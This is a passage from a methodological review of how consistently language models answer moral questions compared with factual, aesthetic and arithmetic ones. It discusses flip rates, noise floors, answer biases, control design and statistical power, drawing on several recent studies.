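In the three model families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often. They interpret double "no" answers as a preference for inaction. But "no" always means not intervening in their questions, so a bias towards the word "no" would produce the same result. A model that said "no" 95 per cent of the time regardless of the question would say it to both versions in about 90 per cent of pairs. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means not intervening.

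Even a genuine preference for inaction is not clearly a contradiction. Many people and some moral theories hold that killing is worse than letting die, and someone with that view could consistently refuse both to order a death and to interfere with a friend's decision. Lee and colleagues count answers as consistent when they favor the same outcome, which is reasonable only for someone who thinks outcomes are what matters. They report that an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which used the same kind of design with 13 pairs of vignettes, found a stronger omission bias in models than in people.

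The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30 per cent in the 218 cases on which the imitation philosophers disagreed, compared with about 12 per cent in a sample of the cases the researchers left out. Inherited conflict between moral traditions would produce this difference if it made models inconsistent. Huang's formula also predicts the difference, because cases that divide philosophers are likely to lie near a model's midpoint, where any pull towards "no" has the most effect.

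Lee and colleagues had no non-moral control, though one would be easy to construct. For example, a friend could be waiting for instructions to paint a fence green, or be about to paint it unless someone objects. Models that also decline to intervene in the fence case have a general bias toward inaction or toward answering "no".

### Rewriting the story

People who bring their problems to a model differ much more in how they tell the story than in how they phrase a yes/no question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and others decide who was at fault. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in several ways. Four models, all since superseded, then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information.

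Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, while edits that the researchers describe as changes of point of view changed 24.3 per cent. The noise floor was 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the model, so they concluded that the small edits had little effect beyond chance and the changes of point of view had a large effect.

Their noise floor is too high for this comparison. It is the share of posts on which three runs of the same prompt did not all agree, which averages 8.3 per cent. When one run differs from the other two, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two single runs disagree about two thirds as often, or 5.5 per cent of the time. The researchers compared each edited version with the majority verdict of the three runs, which is steadier than a single run, so the right floor is lower still. The small edits therefore probably did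 have some effect of their own. For GPT-4.1, the rate of 7.3 per cent exceeded even the published floor of 3.9 per cent.

The larger figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. The posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" edit left the point of view unchanged. It removed references to Reddit and the forum's slang, and replaced the usual closing question with "Am I at fault?" The instructions to the judging models also changed, from naming the forum and using its abbreviations, such as NTA for "not the asshole", to asking for an analysis of an ethical dilemma with plainer labels. Together, these changes flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts. The other edit, which also put the story in the third person, flipped 27.3 per cent, so most of the effect appeared without any change of narrator.

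If the forum's idiom caused these flips, they would be the best evidence for inheritance in the studies discussed here. A post full of forum slang resembles the forum's threads, where most verdicts favour the narrator, while a plain version resembles other writing about ethics, and a model may have learned different standards from the two. But the experiment changed the labels and instructions along with the idiom, and those could also have changed the verdicts. A better experiment would change only the idiom. It would also ask factual questions about each post before and after the edits, such as who paid the rent, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not do. If those answers changed as often as the verdicts, the idiom would be affecting how the model reads the story and not its moral standards in particular.

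Other edits added a sentence that could reasonably affect the verdict. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. After an edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. A model that changes its verdict here may be responding to the wording, or it may be treating his confidence as evidence about how he treated her.

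The researchers also changed the procedure without changing the text. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, where developers usually set out a model's task. Agreement between these structured procedures was 67.6 per cent. On the unedited posts in this experiment, the verdict changed in 22 to 28 per cent of comparisons between two procedures.

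Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than any change to the story, but their samples do not quite support that comparison. For the experiment on procedures, they chose equal numbers of posts from each of four verdict categories, although more than half of all verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. That verdict was the most stable, so this sample overrepresented unstable cases. Procedure clearly has a large effect, but how it compares with the effect of rewriting the story remains uncertain.

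Extended reasoning made the verdicts only slightly more consistent. In the two model families where the researchers could compare a model with a reasoning version of itself, the share of cases with the same verdict under all three procedures rose by 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points.

### What has to be removed first

A better test of whether two wordings of the house question lead to contradictory verdicts would ask each wording in eight forms, combining "approve" or "oppose", two printed orders of the answers, and two assignments of letters to "yes" and "no". Researchers would run every form several times and average the results for each wording, counting answers for the sale as positive and answers against it as negative. A tendency to choose a particular position, a particular letter or "yes" would raise the score in half of the forms and lower it in the other half, so its effect would largely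 cancel out. The wordings would still contradict each other if one average favoured the sale, the other opposed it, and the difference between them was larger than the variation between repeated runs of a single wording.

Averaging reveals little about the stance of a model that gives the affirmative answer to almost everything, because all its averages will be close to zero. Researchers would need ratings or free text instead. Averaging also cannot correct a comparison in which the two wordings describe morally different situations, as the two versions of the deer case may, or one in which the idiom, instructions and labels all changed at once.

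In Huang's ratings, which don't use the yes/no format, the largest part of the remaining variation between versions, about 45 per cent, came from whether the question asked what was "acceptable", what was "right" or what one "should" do. Part of this may be justified, since selling the house could be acceptable without being what the man should do. Part of it could reflect conflict between moral vocabularies, which the inheritance hypothesis gives us reason to look for. But a model might also rate a film differently when "good" becomes "enjoyable", so researchers would have to test comparable non-moral questions in the same way.

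## How can moral questions be compared fairly with factual, aesthetic and arithmetic ones?

Suppose a model reverses its answers to 24 per cent of moral questions when researchers reword them, but to only 5 per cent of factual ones. The gap could come from the moral subject matter, or from the moral questions being longer, using a different answer scale, or being closer calls for the model. A fair comparison keeps such features the same across moral and non-moral questions. The moral excess is then the inconsistency on the moral questions minus the inconsistency on the non-moral ones.

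Badly matched controls can make a model look specially sensitive to morality when it isn't. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the internal components that move a model's answer to prompts ending in "is morally". In a pilot on a small Llama model, these components moved the answer 2.25 times as much on moral prompts as on controls about neutral matters, such as the weather in Paris. The controls also had different endings, such as "is typically", and different answer words. When the researchers switched to non-moral judgements with the same ending and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03. The pilot cannot show whether the ending, the answer words or the neutral subject inflated the first figure, but it rules out moral content as the cause.

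### Making the questions alike

Every question should offer two opposed answers, so that any change of answer is a reversal. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They told four model families to pick exactly one labelled option for both exam questions and survey questions about political views and values, and they made the same seven kinds of change to both. But the survey questions kept their graded scales, so a step from "agree" to "strongly agree" would count as a change of answer, while exam questions have no options that differ only in degree.

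The four kinds of question also need the same layout. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, put a few sample questions before each test question and changed only the character that separated the samples. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, accuracy with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 percentage points in three small open-weight models and by 46 points in GPT-4o. The character affected accuracy in history and philosophy as well as in science and maths. Newer models may be less sensitive to layout, but a study that laid out its moral and factual questions differently could still find a gap caused by layout rather than content.

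Hedged answers and refusals can also distort the comparison. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, the software could not classify 3.2 to 8.7 per cent of responses as yes or no, often because the model had hedged or refused. If a model hedges more on moral questions and researchers discard those answers, they lose the cases where it was least settled, and the moral flip rate comes out too low. It is safer to count "no verdict" as a separate outcome in every domain.

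Each question then needs the eight forms described in the previous section, which reverse the question, the printed order of the answers and the meaning of the labels. This also works outside ethics. For example, "Is 17 × 24 more than 400?" can be reversed to "Is 17 × 24 less than 400?" Researchers can then measure any bias towards "no" separately in each domain instead of assuming it is equally strong in all of them.

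### Checking the paraphrases

A changed answer only counts as a contradiction if both wordings should get the same answer, and even carefully reviewed rewrites sometimes change what the answer should be. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had language models turn exam questions into true/false, fill-in and open questions, and had other models review the results. Three people then checked a sample and judged that 97.8 per cent of the rewrites kept the meaning but only 91.7 per cent kept the correct answer. With rewrites of that quality, a perfectly consistent model would seem to contradict itself on about 8 per cent of questions. Plain paraphrases are easier to get right than changes of format, but if those of moral questions were even a few percentage points less accurate than those of other questions, models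 could wrongly seem more inconsistent on moral questions.

The moral paraphrases are likely to be worse than the others, because people disagree about which details matter morally. Liga and colleagues' procedure for checking their prompts could help. Five annotators, who did not know what each pair of phrases was meant to test, said which phrase was better and rated how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five gave the intended answers, which left 227 of 242 pairs. The equivalent rule for paraphrases would be to keep a pair only if at least four of five checkers with different moral outlooks agree that the two wordings must get the same verdict.

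*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also had two judges reject any paraphrase whose wording had not changed substantially, since moving one comma tests very little. The amount of change should therefore be similar across domains. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven French tasks, including moral judgement and mathematics, by adding typing errors or removing accents in the same share of words in each task, up to about 10 per cent. It left numbers alone, because altering a number can change the correct answer.

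Typing errors are easy to match across domains but reveal little about the effect of moral vocabulary. Other rewordings can change a question's frame or its content. Frames such as "Is it true that …?" and "Would you agree that …?" can introduce any question, so changing them gives the cleanest comparison between domains. Replacing "his promise to his mother" with "what he owes his mother" changes the content and has no exact counterpart in arithmetic, but changes of this kind are more likely to make a model switch from one moral outlook to another. The flip rates for frame and content changes should therefore be reported in separate columns.

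### Subtracting the noise floor

The flip rate between two wordings includes the noise floor, which is how often answers flip when the same prompt is rerun, so researchers have to measure both. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used three runs, notes that a study that runs each prompt once "cannot compute its own noise floor".

The subtraction has a simple meaning. Let *p* be the probability that the model allows the sale of the house under one wording, and *q* the probability under another. One run of each wording will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The noise floor, averaged over the two wordings, is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

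flip rate − noise floor = (*p* − *q*)²

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the flip rate is 42 per cent and the noise floor is 33 per cent. The excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the difference between *p* and *q*. If the rewording has no effect, *p* equals *q* and the excess is zero, however inconsistent the model is. Squaring shrinks small shifts to almost nothing, so a wording that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only one point.

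The subtraction is still needed when the temperature is set to zero, as it was in Kamal and colleagues' study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that this setting only hides the uncertainty. A model that favours an answer by 51 to 49 then looks as decided as one that favours it by 99 to 1, although a very small change will reverse the first.

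The definition of a flip also has to be the same in each domain. *PSF-Med* counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer to the original, so this rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing the answer, one paraphrase gives a flip rate of 10 per cent and five give 41 per cent. The share of disagreeing pairs does not grow this way. On 500 questions for which the researchers computed both measures, the two were closely correlated (0.94) and ranked the models in the same order, but their values are not interchangeable.

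### What each control contributes

Researchers need several control domains because arithmetic differs from ethics in several ways at once, and a comparison with arithmetic alone can't separate the effects of those differences. One difference is source conflict, the degree to which documents in the training text give incompatible answers to a question. Another is whether the people who disagree have built up traditions of argument.

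| Domain | Example | Source conflict | Rival traditions of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Is 17 × 24 more than 400? | Almost none | No |
| Settled facts | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Little | No |
| Obscure facts | Does one rare isotope have a longer half-life than another? | Little, because few texts mention it | No |
| Contested facts | Did one poet compose both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*? | High | Schools of scholarship |
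| Simple taste | Is vanilla ice cream nicer than chocolate? | High | No |
| Art criticism | Is a perfect copy of a painting a lesser work than the original? | High | Yes |
| Morality | May the man sell his mother's house? | High on contested questions | Yes |

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic question instead of relying on what people have written, and nobody defends the few wrong sums in its training text. Flips in its arithmetic answers therefore show how much inconsistency comes from the form of the question and from calculation errors when sources don't conflict.

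Easy sums are useless for this comparison because of a floor effect. If a model gets 17 × 24 right under every wording, its flip rate is zero, the lowest possible, so researchers cannot tell how strongly the wordings influence the model. Settled dilemmas hid the biases in Huang's study in the same way. Harder sums help. For example, whether 4,817 × 362 is more than 1.74 million is a close call for a model that has to answer at once, because the product exceeds that figure by only 3,754. A model that writes out its working may find even this easy, so researchers have to adjust the difficulty to each model and setting.

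Contested facts are the most informative control, because people and texts disagree widely about them but the subject isn't moral. A question can also be difficult for a model because it has seen hardly any relevant text, as may be the case with half-lives. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports flips separately for facts that a model originally got right and facts it got wrong, which is one way to separate ignorance from instability. A control set of obscure facts does this more directly, because there is little information about them and little conflict.

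Questions of simple taste add a case in which people disagree but don't try to resolve the disagreement. Many people prefer vanilla and many prefer chocolate, but neither group has developed a body of arguments for its preference. Art critics do argue from competing premises. Some judge a painting by its form, others by what it expresses or by its place in history, so they can reach opposite verdicts on a copied painting. If a model is as unstable on art criticism as on ethics, but much steadier on ice cream, rival traditions of argument are a more likely cause than morality itself.

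Aesthetic questions need screening before they can serve as a control. Whether a novel is worse for being cruel to its characters is partly a moral question, so it would bring the moral conflict into the control. Liga and colleagues' annotators caught problems of this kind. In the 15 pairs that failed, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. The study's aesthetic pairs concern workmanship, such as trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion, and would not draw out disagreements between rival schools of criticism.

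Manners, prudence and the quality of evidence make good additional controls because questions about them can be worded almost identically to moral ones. Liga and colleagues also found that models process them similarly. In 14 models, they took the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that seemed most specific to moral prompts. Relative to all the heads, those ten contributed as much to judgements about manners, prudence, workmanship and evidence as to moral ones (pooled ratio 1.00, margin of error 0.92 to 1.07). The ratio doesn't measure how consistent the judgements are, but it makes non-moral judgements of conduct a closer comparison than facts about cities.

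### Close calls

The largest remaining problem is that a model's margin, which is how strongly it favours its leading answer over the alternative, may be smaller on one set of questions than on the other. If the model gives its leading answer with probability *p*, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.02 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.42 when *p* is 0.7, so the question with the lower *p* looks about twenty times as unstable even though nothing has changed between the runs.

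Rewording also mainly reverses slight preferences. For each of six models, Yu and colleagues took the questions it had originally answered correctly and sorted them into four equal groups by the gap in probability between the top two answers. In every model, rewording turned the most answers from right to wrong in the group with the smallest gaps. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a medical image model. When a question whose answer changed with rewording is paired at random with one whose answer did not, the model is less certain about the first in 82 per cent of pairs.

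A high margin on one version of a moral case does not guarantee the same verdict on another. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how often models gave a moral verdict a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Models with more of these close calls generally flipped more, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the original scenarios and still often reversed their verdicts when a variation added an emotional or consequentialist consideration. These reversals are not necessarily contradictions, because the added considerations may be morally relevant.

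An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a model has *p* = 0.7 on half of the moral questions and a fifth of the factual ones, and *p* = 0.99 on the rest. Repeated runs will disagree on 22 per cent of the moral questions and 10 per cent of the factual ones. This 12-point difference disappears when we compare only questions with the same *p*.

Comparing questions in this way is called matching on margin. Researchers can read the margin from the probabilities of the answer tokens, if the developer makes them available, or estimate it from repeated runs. They should use one set of wordings to measure the margin and another to count the flips. Otherwise a chance run of split answers would make a question's margin look smaller than it is and also raise its flip rate. Liga and colleagues describe the same problem with components, which look more specialised than they are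 when researchers test them on the prompts used to select them.

### How matching can hide the effect

Matching questions on margin can remove the effect being studied. If the inheritance hypothesis is right, conflicting sources may produce contradictions partly by lowering the margin. For instance, a base model that reproduces a 60–40 split among writers has *p* = 0.6 on the house question, and therefore a low margin.

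Suppose researchers match the house question with an obscure factual question on which the model also has *p* = 0.6, because it has little information. Both questions have the same flip rate, so the moral excess is zero. The researchers might conclude that source conflict plays no part, although it explains every flip on the moral question. Similarly, a study of smoking that compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would miss most of the harm.

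Without matching, researchers could make the opposite error and attribute lower margins on moral questions to their moral content, even if the margins are lower for reasons unrelated to any conflict in the sources. The moral questions may be longer or vaguer, or post-training may have made the model cautious about them.

Researchers should therefore report both the unmatched and the matched analysis. The unmatched analysis shows whether the model contradicts itself more on moral questions, for whatever reason. The matched analysis shows whether it does so more than we would expect from its indecision. If an excess appears only in the unmatched analysis, the margins explain it statistically, but the reason for the low margins is still unknown.

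Source conflict can still have a measurable effect after questions are matched on average margin, if the wording determines which side the model follows. Suppose two questions each have an average probability of "yes" of 0.6 across two wordings. On the obscure fact, the probability is 0.6 under both wordings, so the flip rate and the noise floor are both 48 per cent and nothing remains after subtraction. On the house question, it is 0.95 when the wording mentions the operation first and 0.25 when it mentions the deathbed promise first. The flip rate is then 72.5 per cent and the noise floor is 23.5 per cent, which leaves 49 points. For this comparison, researchers have to match questions on the average margin over many wordings, because the margin under a single wording would put these two in different groups. They also need to balance the order of the facts, because a generic bias, such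 as favouring whatever comes first, could produce the same effect.

### Estimating source conflict

To find out why a margin is low, researchers need a measure of source conflict that does not depend on the model's answers. The most direct approach is to search the training text, which is possible only for models whose developers have released it. For each question, researchers would collect the passages that take a side, have people label each one as for or against, and calculate the probability that two passages picked at random disagree. If a share *s* of the passages is in favour, that probability is 2*s*(1 − *s*). A 60–40 split gives 0.48, and a 98–2 split gives 0.04.

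It is hard to decide which passages count. No document discusses this man's house, so the researchers would have to look for passages about promises to the dying and about the medical needs of relatives, and the result would depend on their search terms. A writer may quote a view in order to reject it. An essay that occurs thousands of times in the text should probably carry more weight than one that occurs once. Tone matters too. A scholar writing about Homer may say that the question is open, and a model trained on such writing learns to report a disagreement. An advice columnist may just give a verdict, from which the model learns to take a side.

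Human judgements of how contested a question is are easier to collect and can serve as a substitute. MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of moral scenarios, sorts its cases by ambiguity. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used 587 of its low-ambiguity and 680 of its high-ambiguity scenarios to test whether verdicts survive a change in the order of the options. These labels can be used for the moral questions. Annotators would have to rate the historical and scientific questions on the same scale, so that "contested" means about the same for both kinds. Human ratings are still only a proxy, because people may find a case difficult even though most texts agree about it, or easy even though the texts are divided.

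### Three invented results

The core of the design is a table of four cells that sorts questions by domain and by how contested they are. The flip rates below are invented, and we assume a noise floor of zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column shows the difference of differences, which is the effect of contestedness on the flip rate for moral questions minus its effect for factual ones.

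| Result | Contested moral | Settled moral | Contested factual | Settled factual | Effect of contestedness: moral | Effect of contestedness: factual | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 6% | 20% | 5% | 18 points | 15 points | 3 points |
| B | 24% | 22% | 6% | 5% | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| C | 24% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 18 points | 2 points | 16 points |

The model contradicts itself on 24 per cent of contested moral questions in all three results, so testing only those questions could not distinguish the results. In result A, the model's answers to contested questions are unstable whatever the subject, and morality adds little. In result B, its answers to moral questions are unstable even when nearly everybody agrees about them, so disagreement among people cannot be the main cause. In result C, its answers are unstable only on questions that are both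 moral and contested.

The difference of differences identifies result C but hardly separates A from B. To tell those two apart, we need the average gap between the domains, which is 2.5 points in A, 17.5 in B and 9 in C. A study that reported only the interaction between domain and contestedness would therefore miss the most striking feature of result B, its large average gap.

A small interaction may also depend on the choice of scale. In result A, contested moral questions flip four times as often as settled ones (24 against 6 per cent), and so do contested factual questions (20 against 5 per cent). The interaction of 3 percentage points therefore appears when we subtract the rates but disappears when we compare their ratios. Result C does not have this problem, since its ratios are 4 and 1.4. The choice of scale matters in practice because the usual statistical models for such data use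 odds, not percentage points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalised linear mixed models, which can also estimate how difficult each question is. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

### How many questions a study needs

Small differences between flip rates require large numbers of questions. Suppose we want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between rates *a* and *b*, using a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference. With a single pair of answers for each question, the number of questions in each cell is approximately

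*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

The two contested cells in result A are at 24 per cent and 20 per cent. Telling them apart takes about 1,680 questions per cell. This comes from the formula 7.85 × (0.1824 + 0.16) / 0.0016, where 7.85 depends on the chosen error rates.

Detecting an interaction takes more questions, because all four cells contribute uncertainty. For the 3 points in result A, we add *a*(1 − *a*) for each of the four rates, which comes to 0.446, and divide by 0.03² instead. The answer is about 3,900 questions per cell, or 15,600 altogether. The 16 points in result C would need only about 110 per cell. A study with a few hundred questions can therefore detect a pattern like C, but finding no interaction would not rule out one of 3 points.

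Asking each question in more ways reduces the number of questions needed. If researchers compare *k* pairs of wordings for every question, and flips on the same question have a correlation of *r*, the required number falls to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the original. With eight pairs and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,680 questions become about 650, so the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice would be just enough for the contested moral cell. But at that correlation, no number of pairs can bring the requirement below 504, because some questions are more prone to flipping than others and only adding questions averages out that variation.

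*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* gives a general formula for this trade-off. In a simplified form, the uncertainty of an average score is

variance = *Q*/*N* + *W*/*V* + *I*/(*NV*) + *E*/(*NVR*)

for *N* questions, *V* wordings and *R* runs. *Q* is the variation between questions, *W* the variation between wordings, *I* the variation in how a wording affects different questions, and *E* the variation between identical runs. Extra runs reduce only the last term. In the study's analysis of MMLU, running every prompt three times with one wording left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and, later, on more wordings. The extra runs in a cross-domain study are still necessary for the noise floor, but two or three should do.

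The second term does not shrink when researchers add questions, so a large study can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. In the same work, language models scored pairs of chatbot answers that people had also voted on. With one prompt and one scoring model, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the right value only 78 per cent of the time once there were 2,000 pairs, because they had narrowed around a result specific to that prompt. If moral and factual questions share their wordings, any effect that a wording has equally on both domains cancels in the comparison, but any additional effect on moral questions remains.

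The questions must also be largely independent of each other. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested 262 reworded prompts based on 34 situations, and calculated its margins of error from the situations. Huang ran 1.35 million trials and likewise used the dilemma as the unit of analysis, which left at most eighteen dilemmas for any comparison. By this standard, 1,680 variants of the house case would count as one question.

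## Are models less consistent on moral questions than on others?

In the most direct comparison so far, Kamal and colleagues reported in July 2026 that four model families changed their answers somewhat more often on surveys of political views and values than on exam questions. Only part of the survey material concerns morality, though, and about two thirds of the difference comes from changing the prompt's layout and the order of the options. Studies with other designs have found a larger difference, no difference, or greater inconsistency on some non-moral questions.

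### Exam questions and value surveys

The exam questions came from MMLU, ARC (school science) and CulturalBench-Easy (knowledge of different cultures). The surveys were the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench (a collection of statements about values). The models belonged to the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

For each question and each kind of prompt change, the researchers calculated the share of versions that received the model's most common answer. If nine of ten versions get "agree", the score is 0.9. The average was 0.849 for the exam questions and 0.787 for the surveys.

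| Change to the prompt | Exam questions | Surveys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

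The overall averages give each row equal weight. Without the option-order row, they are 0.91 and 0.86. The last four rows change only words or spelling, and the difference for those rows averages 2.3 percentage points.

The option-order scores may not measure whether a model keeps choosing the same option. A model that answers a question correctly in every order has chosen the same option each time, so the average score cannot be lower than the share of questions answered correctly in every order. A score of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models did this on fewer than half of the exam questions. Very weak models might score that low, but the same figure could arise if the software compared the printed letters and ignored which options they stood for. This error is more likely for the surveys, because Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through each reordering "when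 one exists", and a survey question has none. A model that always chose "agree" could then seem inconsistent whenever "agree" moved from A to D.

The gap between the two kinds of question was 13 points under changes to layout, such as separators and spacing, but almost zero under near-synonyms. This fits small margins between answers on the survey questions better than it fits a switch between moral vocabularies, which should depend on wording. But the study is a weak test of such switches, because its paraphrases reword the instruction to choose an option, not the statement the model has to judge. The surveys' graded scales also inflate the gap.

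The results also cannot separate moral questions from political ones. The World Values Survey covers whether acts such as abortion can be justified, but it includes questions on trust, religion and government too, and the study reports no separate scores for the moral items. The study omits the number of questions and the model versions. The model families differed as well. In Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the kind of change mattered most on the surveys, but in Qwen it mattered most on the science questions.

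### Controversial and uncontroversial topics

Models might do worse on value surveys because people disagree about values. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared controversial topics, such as euthanasia and religious freedom, with uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving and national parks. They used models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4 wrote the questions. The collection has 3,793 questions on 180 topics, or about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics including translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

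The researchers compared each model's answers across paraphrases, different questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and free-text formats, and languages. Large models were fairly consistent on all four measures, but less so on controversial topics. Across different questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was only about 17 per cent more consistent.

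A tendency to answer "yes" could produce part of this gap. In the English questions about American topics, "yes" expressed support for the topic in 94 per cent of the uncontroversial questions but only 65 per cent of the controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore take opposite sides in about 11 per cent of random pairs of uncontroversial questions and 45 per cent of random pairs of controversial ones. Someone may also have good reason to answer two questions on one topic differently, such as thinking euthanasia immoral but still wanting it to be legal.

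Comparing answers to paraphrased questions avoids both problems, and the models were also less consistent on controversial topics in that comparison. But euthanasia is a moral question as well as a controversial one, while Thanksgiving is hardly controversial or moral. The study includes no controversial factual questions, so it cannot show whether controversy or moral content made the answers less consistent.

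Moore and colleagues also found that base models were generally more consistent than the assistants built from them. Their measure of inconsistency runs from 0 to about 0.46 for questions with two options. Across questions on the same American topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19, with topics ranging from 0 to 0.45. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Its base model averaged 0.12, with topics ranging from 0.07 to 0.20.

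This result is compatible with a conflict that was already in the base model and with one that post-training introduced. Under the inheritance hypothesis, a conflict in the pre-training text should already show in the base model, but this measure could miss it because it compares the probabilities a model gives to the options under different questions. A base model that divided its probability 60–40 over euthanasia every time would score as perfectly consistent, although its sampled answers would often disagree. If post-training then pushed some of those probabilities towards 1 and others towards 0, the model would score as inconsistent.

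The steadiness of base models also extends beyond questions about values. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on cause and effect, using sentences and their paraphrases. Only models without further training gave fairly stable probabilities. Only the base version of Qwen 7B gave probabilities that correlated strongly between paraphrases, at above 0.7, while the other models averaged below 0.2.

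Moore and colleagues asked 84 people several questions about a topic and another 81 people several paraphrases of the same question. People's inconsistency across questions on a topic averaged 0.29, higher than Llama 3's 0.19. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a person's plain "yes" counts as a probability of 1, while a model can split its probability between answers. A model that moved from 60–40 in favour of euthanasia to 60–40 against would reverse its leading answer but score less than a sixth of the maximum inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of moral questions affect people too, and that it is unsettled whether they affect models more.

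### One measure for several domains

Comparing paraphrase results from separate studies can make models look more consistent on moral questions than on factual ones. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026), five model families kept their verdict on at least nine of ten reworded moral cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used six benchmarks whose questions have correct answers, and found that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for only about 70 to 85 per cent of questions.

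The moral study, however, reworded each case only once. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of flipping the answer, 95 per cent of questions would keep their answer through one rewording but only 77 per cent through five. The study's margin of error is about 20 points either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from being consistent on ten out of ten pairs to nine when it reasoned before answering. That one flip could be chance, since three runs of an identical prompt gave differing verdicts on up to 7 of the study's 100 scenarios.

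In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) used the same measure of consistency on moral and non-moral material. They gave a model five paraphrases of each question and had a language model state the rule of thumb behind each answer, such as "people should keep their promises". The more similar the five rules were, the higher the consistency score. Their main dataset covers 10,000 moral scenarios. They also ran the procedure on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and on 1,000 items from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can recognise the sensible continuation of a passage.

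The study aimed to show that accurate models are not always consistent, and the researchers did not compare the three domains. But nine models have scores in all three, and they average 0.38 on the moral questions, 0.38 on TruthfulQA and 0.30 on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag average is low because of five early OPT models. The other four models averaged 0.48 on HellaSwag and 0.50 on the moral questions.

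These models showed no more inconsistency on moral questions than on others. The measure might have missed a difference, because it scores how similar texts are, and "he should sell the house" is very similar to "he should not sell the house". Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements of whether answers meant the same thing. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier.

In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a Gemini model each of their questions 30 times in identical words, reduced each response to its core claim, and measured how much the claims differed. Average instability was 0.192 for four philosophical questions without a settled answer and 0.105 for four questions with a checkable answer. With so few questions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance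 about 6 per cent of the time if the two kinds did not differ (*p* = 0.057).

More questions of the same kind would not establish whether models are less consistent on moral questions. Only one of the four philosophical questions is about morality, and it asks whether there are moral facts, not what anyone should do. Its instability was 0.197, the same as for the question of whether people discover or invent mathematics.

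The measure also counts changes that don't affect the answer. The model answered all the checkable questions correctly in all 30 runs, but one of them, about computer code, had an instability of 0.187, slightly more than the question about free will (0.181). Some of the variation must therefore lie in how the model explained its answer. Balani and Panda also reduced the two kinds of response differently. They used a stance and a reason for the philosophical questions, and a conclusion and a method for the checkable ones. This could itself produce a difference in measured instability. Repeating a prompt measures only the noise floor, which is the variation that occurs when the prompt stays the same.

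### Facts and morals under social pressure

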